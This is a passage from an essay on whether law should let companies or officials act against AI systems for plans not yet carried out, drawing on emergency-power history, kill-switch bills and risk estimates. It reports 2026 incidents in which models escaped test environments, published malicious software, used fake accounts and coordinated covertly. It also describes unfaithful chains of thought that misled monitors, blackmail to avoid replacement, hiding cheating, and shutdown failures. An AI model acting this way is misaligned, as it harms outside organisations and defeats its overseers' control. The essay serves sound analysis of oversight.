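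South Korea's president Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some soldiers hesitated. Legislators got inside and voted the declaration down within hours, and Yoon later lost his office.

In all these cases, people outside the government could see the power and had some means of ending it. The British detentions also had a clear end point, because everyone could tell when the war was over. A power to detain people who might be planning a catastrophe would have no such end point.

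### "Emergency Powers for Good"

In a more recent article, "Emergency Powers for Good", Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos accept that emergencies bring lasting change and ask when that change is legitimate. In a reply to critics, *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* (Chachko and Linos), they defend two main tests. An emergency measure must have broad support across party lines, and it must not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They also require time limits and court review, and they mean the framework only for stable democracies.

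Of the three American measures examined in detail, Donald Trump's use of emergency money for a border wall and Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt fail. George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes, because he, President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress all backed it.

Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that the Senate had just voted down a rescue and many Republicans opposed it, so if that counts as consensus, almost anything could. They write for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, but their objection is fair. They also argue that frightened people agree to things they would normally resist, while opponents keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. They see a contradiction in putting a time limit on a measure whose whole purpose is to change things permanently.

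Chachko and Linos answer that the second test guards against a consensus driven by fear. The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 would have failed that test, because it was popular and fell on one vulnerable minority. The test would do less to protect the man with the diary, since he belongs to no protected group and a proposal to lock up people who dream of massacres might win every vote in the legislature. Chachko and Linos had car makers and European budgets in mind, and cross-party support is much better evidence that a loan is wise than that a particular prisoner is dangerous.

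### No exception, or a better one?

Israel had no publicly approved exception before 1987, but its interrogators used force anyway and lied about it in court. They acted under internal directives that the agency often amended on ministers' initiative. This history makes the Landau case weaker evidence than an absolutist might think that no exception of this kind can work. A public prohibition does not stop officials who believe they are saving lives, but it denies them public approval and gives judges a clear rule to enforce once the facts come out. The improvement after 1999, when the court took away the general permission, suggests that these effects matter a good deal.

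The evidence that written safeguards work is weak, although people who favour an exception usually say that the next one will have better safeguards. Annual renewal ended 28-day detention but not the Belmarsh detentions. One political scientist recently matched countries in which elected leaders had eroded democracy with similar countries in which they had not, covering 50 episodes in all. Lower political polarisation, which drafters cannot write into law, made more difference than any single formal institution.

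Safeguards are still useful. Volokh argues that a firm constitutional limit can make a first step safer, because people who would accept a narrow power can vote for it with less worry about what comes next. Powers also seem more likely to stay limited when they are expensive to use. Control orders may have stayed rare because watching each suspect was expensive, whereas the chair and sack used in interrogations cost almost nothing.

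The record therefore gives the strongest grounds for opposing a standing permission that an agency applies in secret, on its own judgement of the danger, and much weaker grounds for opposing a temporary, public power to impose mild restrictions that are burdensome to maintain. Detaining people for their intentions would be harder to keep within limits than the Landau rules were, because misuse would leave so little evidence. Ghaneimat could show the judges the marks on his body, but a man whom the police detained for a plan he never had would have no comparable evidence.

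## Does existential risk from AI differ in kind from earlier security threats?

Someone can accept that emergency powers tend to spread and that misuse is hard to detect, and still want an exception for AI. They might argue that the Belmarsh detentions and the Landau rules were responses to bombers, who kill dozens or hundreds of people, whereas AI could kill everyone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so recovery is impossible. An AI system also differs from any human suspect because its maker can read its reasoning, switch it off and copy it.

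The risk of extinction is not unique to AI, since a lethal enough virus would also allow no recovery. The points about reading, switching off and copying apply only to AI, but they may not support an exception to the rule.

### No second chance

Governments often learn about a danger from the harm it does, as they did with asbestos. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, which is a good reason to take precautions before anyone can prove that extinction is likely.

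The possibility that AI could cause human extinction is no reason to trust predictions about who will cause it, because those predictions are hard to check. A police force can compare its suspects with past bombers and find out how often it was wrong. Officials have no past human extinctions to compare with, so one who exaggerates the danger tenfold may never discover the mistake. People can still learn from lesser failures, such as an AI system breaking into a company's computers. The argument that AI risk differs in kind is therefore strongest if the first serious failure would cause extinction.

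"Existential" can also cover much more than extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that Bostrom's influential definition includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived well for the next billion years without major new technology. An official could then restrain people who wanted to stop AI research and claim to be preventing a catastrophe. If the reason for an exception is that nobody recovers from extinction, the exception should cover only extinction or something very close to it.

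Supporters of an exception also argue that the first visible act may come too late, as Justice Jackson argued about the Communists in *Dennis*. Suppose an AI system could copy itself onto outside computers with a single command, and nobody could then find all the copies. A company that had to wait for the command would act too late. But the laboratory worker poses the same danger, since nobody can recover the virus once he has opened the vial. In both cases the authorities can act on an earlier step, as the Model Penal Code allows.

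In one well-documented attack, an AI system took many steps before it published malicious software. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computers during a security exercise that was meant to be a simulation. The model reached the real internet at its 30th action and settled on its plan between the 60th and the 69th. It did not publish the malicious software that outsiders installed until around its 1,400th action. In between, it tried to register with many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to get money. Someone watching could have stopped it at any of those points without relying on its intentions.

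A more capable AI system might need fewer steps to cause a catastrophe, or hide them better. The argument that waiting for it to act would leave us too late to respond could then hold, but only for systems with those abilities.

### "Arguments of humanity"

When governments have claimed to be fighting for survival, they have usually meant the survival of a nation or its institutions, as Britain did when it derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights over the threat from al-Qaeda. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to existential risk from AI because many people reasonably feared that a nuclear war could end civilisation or even the human species.

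According to Cremer and Kemp, that fear led the American government to give the president the power to launch a nuclear attack alone and to build an unprecedented system of secrecy around the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They call the wider pattern, in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority, the "Stomp Reflex". Letting one person decide had a military purpose, since missiles could arrive within half an hour. But presidents still have that power decades later, which suggests that even a real danger can concentrate power for a long time.

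The political theorist Schmelzle (2020), in *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument"), explains why claims about human survival might be especially powerful. He starts from the theory of securitisation, the political process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that warrants extraordinary measures. Once a government securitises an issue, people may still argue about how to respond, but anyone who questions whether it is a threat loses credibility. The government can then ask for powers it would not normally get.

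In ordinary security debates, opponents of a security measure can argue that safety is only one value among several. German campaigners against the mass storage of communications data made this argument in the 2000s under the slogan "Freedom instead of fear". Schmelzle thinks it is much harder to make when humanity's survival is at stake, because every other value depends on there being people. Almost any measure can then seem proportionate. He worries about justified emergency measures as well as abuses, since both can suspend people's rights and their control over the government.

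Everything else people value depends on survival, but it does not follow that every small increase in the chance of survival is worth any sacrifice. People need food to enjoy music, but they still buy concert tickets rather than spend all their money on insurance against famine. The argument that survival justifies any sacrifice may still persuade frightened voters.

A government that uses such arguments also takes a political risk, because citizens may conclude that it has no right to rule if it fails to protect them, and some may then act on their own. Schmelzle cites activists who damaged about 80 large cars in Manchester over climate change, and someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could attack a data centre for similar reasons. His argument consists of plausible scenarios and a few examples, mostly about climate change. Climate change is also evidence against the strongest version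 of his fear, because decades of warnings about humanity's future have led to very little emergency rule.

Claims about human survival can also weaken the act requirement between states. Cremer and Kemp quote an early proposal by Bostrom about tiny robots that could destroy all life. Under this proposal, a country's decision to develop them outside international controls "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and other countries could intervene. Calling a decision an act removes the act requirement. A government that feared another country's AI research could make the same argument.

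Cremer and Kemp are less fair to Bostrom when they describe mass surveillance as his preferred solution, since his paper on the vulnerable world stops short of recommending it. They would rather halt dangerous technologies, and they point to the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. They also want any drastic measures to require the approval of citizens' assemblies. They expect citizens to refuse to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny gain in humanity's long-term prospects, and they are probably right. But citizens might be much less protective of a few unpopular suspects, or of a machine.

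Officials around the world describe AI as a danger in similar language but mean different things by it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words tended to occur within 15 words of each other in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | Safety or security (one word, *anquan*) |
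| Word most closely tied to "safety" | Health | Robustness | Stability |
| How officials treat AI | As a product to certify | As a system to optimise | As part of the infrastructure of society |

In Europe, a power to act against "unsafe" AI might therefore mean keeping a product off the market until its maker had completed the paperwork, while in China it might mean suppressing a system because of what it helped people say. Word associations are only indirect evidence of how officials would use such a power, and the American texts include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Still, the associations suggest that securitisation need not lead to emergency rule, since European officials responded to their fears about AI largely with certification.

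### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Experts do not agree that AI would probably kill everyone. If they did, the political dangers of saying so might be worth accepting. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both exercises predate the AI agents of 2026, so the same people might well answer differently today.

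Some people who work closely with AI systems are very worried. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks AI agents cleverer than any living human could exist within a couple of years, and writes that "Humanity may not survive this transition." Benton knows the technology well, but this judgement is about systems that do not exist yet, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

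In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to break the prediction into a series of claims. He estimated the chance that each would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use | 40% |
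| Some of the agents with wrong goals seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product depends heavily on individual guesses. Lowering the 40% for the difficulty of giving agents the right goals to 10% would reduce the product to about 1.3%, while raising it to 80% would increase the product to about 10%.

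In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the reasoning behind several of these steps. That reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is often useful but denies that this is enough to support the argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. A catastrophe requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

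Some AI systems do end up with wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. But a wrong goal can be harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He also argues that modern language models understand instructions far better than the simple systems in such experiments. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

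Thorstad is right that the argument needs a much stronger premise than its supporters usually defend. His evidence from GPT-4o is less convincing, because a system can explain why something is wrong and then do it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that attacking the real public software repository would not be okay, then concluded it was probably in a simulation and carried on. It also sought passwords, accounts and money, which are forms of power, but only to complete the exercise. This is some evidence that AI agents seek power when it is useful, but hardly any that they would take over the world.

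Academic writing has not settled this question. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that relied on machines becoming conscious. They searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place, so their criticism may not apply to the best current arguments.

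Present systems are easier to assess than future ones. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

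To act on an intention, an official would need to know how likely a particular system with a particular plan is to destroy humanity, and none of these figures measures that. Even if there were a 5% chance that AI would one day destroy humanity, the chance that this system would do so could be far lower, or conceivably higher. A forecast about AI in general is a reason to make laboratories safer and watch their systems, but it is very little evidence about what one of those systems intends.

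### Systems that had already acted

The serious incidents of 2026 provide better evidence about how AI systems cause harm. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real computers of three organisations during security tests, and it later found a fourth case. An outside partner had built exercises that required a model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible.

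Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that check new software. One leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the company's live database. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised the accounts were real. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

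Also in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring their work.

Anthropic found that its models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it published the whole Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

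A rule against intending catastrophe would probably have missed all of this. Criminal lawyers distinguish intending a harm from recklessly risking it, and Anthropic's findings describe recklessness. A search of the models' reasoning for plans to hurt people would have found plans to solve an exercise. A broader search for any plan to attack a computer would have caught Mythos 5 early, but it would also have flagged every model doing the exercise properly, because the exercise was to attack a computer.

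The act requirement would not have protected these systems either, because all of them had acted, some for many hours, before anyone intervened. Anthropic could have stopped Mythos 5 as soon as it reached the real internet without violating that requirement. The company lacked adequate isolation and monitoring, and permission to act on intentions alone would not have provided them.

AI systems have so far caused harm through recklessness, but a more capable system might form a harmful goal of its own and wait for an opportunity to act on it. Past incidents are poor evidence about this risk because a clever system would try to hide its goal. However, an exception designed for systems that plot in secret would do little about harm caused by recklessness.

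### What a system writes and what it does

The most important claimed difference between an AI system and a human suspect is that investigators can read the AI's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before acting. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models. Police have no comparable access to a suspect's reasoning, since a suspect may not keep a diary or may lie in it.

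What a model writes is not always a reliable guide to why it acts. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

The Mythos 5 incident is a more serious example. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real computers because it believed this. In September, after running several experiments, the company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

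When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it noted that a security check "smells like the REAL internet", but then dismissed the idea.

The researchers also rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to the attack and added stronger evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45%, the same share as before. Only telling the model explicitly that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the malicious software by the original route.

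The experiments show that what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation could change a great deal while its behaviour stayed the same. They do not show that it was deliberately lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone. The edited transcripts were also imperfect copies of the original situation. Still, an inspector who relied on the model's reasoning would have been badly misled. In Anthropic's tests, automated monitors that read chains of thought missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

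Models can also change their behavior when they know they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing a fictional executive. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

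A similar dispute followed tests of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

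Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded in August that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affected their behaviour everywhere, but acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company thought. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out bad goals with confidence, and it was not sure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

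If experts with access to internal documents cannot be confident that a model has no dangerous goals, they will also struggle to tell whether a particular plan is sincere. A written plan for mass harm might express a real intention, or it might be fiction or a response to what looks like a test. In its experiments on Mythos 5, Anthropic started with a harmful act and worked backwards to the reasoning. An exception for intentions would need evidence of how often models that write such plans carry them out.

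A company could collect that evidence by running a copy of the system in a sealed environment, provided the system did not recognise the test. The company would have to restart the copy many times from the moment it finished the plan and count how often it took the next step. One run is not enough, as the unreleased research model that stopped its attack shows. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. If a system carried out its plan in 40 of 100 runs, it would be hard to say whether it had a settled intention, but the company would know much more about the danger than a police chief can learn from a diary.

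### Switching off and copying

A company can usually stop one of its AI systems within minutes, whereas the police have to find and arrest a human suspect. If the system is a moral patient, this control makes severe measures against it harder to justify, because they are seldom necessary when staff can cut off its network access.

That control has limits. The systems in the July incidents escaped environments meant to contain them, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall downloaded copies. Control is also dangerous because the same company holds the evidence, decides what the plan means and restrains the system. It may lose money if it stops a popular system, or embarrass itself if it does not. METR's October review depended entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing,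 but the government's suppression of evidence in *Korematsu* shows why outside reviewers should not have to rely on the company's restraint.

Copying an AI model has no close human equivalent. If one copy writes a plan to release a virus, every other copy has the same weights and might write it too, so a company has a reason to check all of them, perhaps thousands at once. A laboratory worker's plan to release a virus would not be evidence that his colleagues were plotting too.

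There is less reason to treat all the copies as guilty. Copies behave differently depending on their instructions and what has happened to them. In the British tests, for example, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. If the copies were moral patients, deleting them all because of one copy's plan would destroy many that had never formed it. Their shared weights are far better evidence than the shared ancestry General DeWitt relied on in 1942, but they are still only evidence of what a copy might do, not of what it has decided.

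Copying also makes some mistakes easier to repair. A company that suspends an AI system by mistake can restart it exactly where it stopped, and the system may notice no gap, although the world will have changed in the meantime. Someone who spends a year in prison because the police misread his diary never gets that year back, so suspending an AI system is easier to justify than locking up a person.

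### Who pays for a mistake

An abusive exception for AI systems could harm people as well as the AI, because people use these systems and it is difficult to police a system's intentions without affecting its users. People could therefore suffer even if the systems are not moral patients.

Finding dangerous plans requires searching a great deal of text. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from testing and training, for further incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found only the four incidents already known. Scanning a company's own tests harms hardly anyone, but a similar search of customers' conversations would expose what people had told the system about their illnesses, marriages and politics, because a model's reasoning usually refers to what the user has said. It might also flag a novelist who asked for help with a story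 about a murderous computer, since the story could contain the kind of plan the search was meant to find.

People could lose access to AI because of somebody else's suspicions. If a company suspends a model because it seems to be planning harm, patients at a hospital that relies on the model may suffer, even if the plan was never serious. A government might forbid foreigners or small developers to use powerful models on the grounds that these users could give the models dangerous goals. Cremer and Kemp observe that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, including large technology firms and powerful states, are often the ones that control surveillance. A rule that let those organisations decide which AI systems had dangerous intentions could protect them from competitors and critics.

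Those critics already complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Bareis and colleagues list the growing power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. People can worry about extinction and still deal with these problems, and better monitoring of AI agents would help with both. The danger is greater if officials can treat the critics as obstacles to human survival, as Schmelzle fears.

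People harmed by a mistaken shutdown would also struggle to challenge it. A detained man knows he is in prison and can ask a court to release him, but a customer may know only that a service has stopped working. If the company has deleted the model, outsiders cannot rerun it to find out whether it would have carried out the plan.

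## What limits would keep an exception for AI systems narrow?

Between July and November 2026, American politicians and one AI company proposed three powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The proposals mainly deal with systems that have misbehaved or are about to, so nobody presented them as exceptions to the act requirement. But anyone drafting an exception would also have to decide what triggers the power, who holds it and when a judge reviews it.

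### Three shutdown powers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the largest commercial AI developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a dangerous ability alone is not enough. But the incident need not be catastrophic. It could be unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, the concealment of a "capability, intention, or action"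 from a monitor, or the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would involve a judge from the start. The Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the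 developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This approach would be roughly the reverse of the one in *Dennis*, where the judges emphasized the gravity of the danger and did not require it to be imminent.

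In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from his administration that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for containing their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The governor's announcement does not define an emergency or mention court review.

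| | House bill | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | An imminent risk of mass harm | An emergency |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Court review | After the order | Before the order | Not mentioned in the announcement |

None of these powers depends on an AI system's intention alone. The House bill mentions intentions only when a system conceals them. Suppose a system writes out a plan for mass harm where staff can read it, then carries on with its ordinary work. It has concealed nothing, and it has probably not "pursued" the goal either, since all the bill's examples of pursuit involve behaviour, such as altering safety restrictions. If it had hidden the same plan from a monitor, the secretary could act. This is a sensible place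 to draw the line, because hiding a plan is an act and makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Anthropic's draft could apply at an earlier stage, although its critics call it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. The draft requires a risk, not an incident, so a written plan could be evidence against a system that had done nothing. The judge would have to decide whether a plan to act next month counted as imminent.

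The House bill may also miss cases its sponsors would want to cover, because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". A week after the sponsors introduced it, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computers during security tests. A lawyer could argue that a test no longer counts as structured testing once the model reaches the real internet, but the bill does not settle the question.

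The three proposals give no weight to the AI system's own interests. Anthropic's draft lists whose losses the judge must consider and does not include the model. The House bill would protect the system from deletion, because it requires a company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown order. But the company must preserve the operating records along with the weights, which suggests that the purpose is to keep evidence.

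### Powers that come before the emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI may make emergency powers normal "before any actual emergency occurs". The fear is widespread. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. They complain that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

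The House bill makes the secretary wait for an incident, but this may not answer the first objection, because concealing a single action from a monitor counts as an incident even if it harms nobody. With thousands of copies of a model at work, a secretary who wanted an incident could probably find one in most weeks, much as Israel's interrogators could always find a likely attack. The order has no end date, and the bill exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws. Both would make it easier for an emergency power to become routine.

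The obvious protection is to require a judge's approval before the government halts a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends this requirement by arguing that the power is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, though he concedes that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should shut a model down first and argue afterwards. He also thinks the government can already do this in practice, and that it did so with Claude Fable 5 in a damaging, improvised way. If he is right, officials would have this power even without legislation, but no rules would govern it, as none governed Israel's before 1987.

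Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree less than they appear to. Cimino compares the draft to the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz points out that a judge applying that law can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting officials suspend a model at once and requiring them to justify the suspension to a judge within a few days. It could also forbid them to do anything irreversible until the judge rules.

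### Finding a switch that works

Legislators also have to know what a shutdown would switch off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that an intervention can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. Larger interventions disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped its developer may require several broad measures at once. Officials therefore have to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and who controls that measure.

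The broadest measures may not even work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity quickly. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

1. The developer detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts the system's network access and cancels its passwords.
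3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities make network companies disconnect it.
6. The authorities cut its power.

Each step can fail. The agent may have passwords nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers the developer does not control. A court can order a reluctant data centre to act, but that takes time. Cutting grid power may not shut a data centre down, since on-site backup power kept data centres running when two recent events cut them off from the grid.

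Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending the firm false records, and the original developer cannot switch it off. The House bill might not help much here, because it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. It would probably not cover the firm running the agent, and at most it would cover the developer, who could not stop the agent anyway.

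These difficulties strengthen the case for acting early. While a system is still on its maker's own computers, staff can usually stop it with the first three steps, which harm few other people. Once it has escaped, officials may have to cut off a data centre that hospitals use. This is a reason to monitor systems and restrict their access early, but not to delete a system that staff can still contain.

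### Safety measures and the welfare of AI systems

Many ordinary AI safety measures would be wrong if a company used them on people. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims note that these measures can involve confinement, deception, surveillance, alteration and death. They conclude that keeping people safe from AI systems is in moderately strong tension with treating those systems well. They recommend looking first for measures that serve both aims and preparing for the conflicts that remain.

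Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that are moral patients, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers test her by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped, and when she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They induce fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops thinking it. They also give her a deep aversion to reflecting on her own values. Even when she behaves well, they regularly erase her memory to keep her from forming a subversive plan.

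That last measure goes beyond punishing an intention, because it prevents the intention from forming. If Emma has anything like a person's interest in free thought, her makers have invaded her *forum internum* more thoroughly than any government has invaded a human's. Bradley and Saad think there is a strong presumption against creating such systems for now, and that developers should solve these problems first. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or even unlikely.

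Emma is a persuasive example partly because she is so much like a human. A language model might not mind losing its memory, or might have no feelings at all, so asking what a human would want in its place isn't enough to work out what it is owed. Bradley and Saad also apply their argument to the near-term successors of today's language models, but it is harder to say what would count as mistreating those systems.

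The more optimistic reply is that many measures serve both safety and welfare. Long has argued elsewhere that the two fields complement each other, since both require understanding AI systems, aligning them and finding ways to cooperate with them. For example, a system that wants to do its work is safer than a resentful one and probably better off.

This reply is convincing about retraining. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. Under enough pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and often kept cheating. A company that retrained a system to stop it writing dangerous plans might lose the warning without removing the danger. People who care about the system's mental integrity therefore have reason to be wary of such retraining, and so do people who care only about their own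 safety.

It may also hold for deletion. A capable system has a reason to hide its plans if it expects its makers to delete it for describing them honestly. It has less reason if it expects them to suspend it, investigate and perhaps restart it. How far present systems respond to such incentives is uncertain, but suspending systems instead of deleting them has few drawbacks and could matter more as systems become more capable.

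But the two aims still conflict in places. Deceptive testing is one of the few ways to find out what a system would do, and it is dishonest even when the testers mean well.

### Eight conditions

Suppose a legislature wanted to let companies or officials act against an AI system for a plan it had not begun to carry out. The failures of earlier exceptions suggest eight conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the system would carry out the plan, and not just that it wrote the plan down.
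2. The chance that it would cause the catastrophe is above a minimum that lawmakers set in advance. The minimum is higher for more severe measures.
3. No milder measure would be effective.
4. The company tries steps it can reverse before any that it cannot.
5. Someone with no stake in the outcome makes the decision.
6. The measure expires on a fixed date unless that person renews it.
7. An outside body reviews the case afterwards, with full access to the evidence.
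8. If the decision was mistaken, those responsible repair the harm as far as possible.

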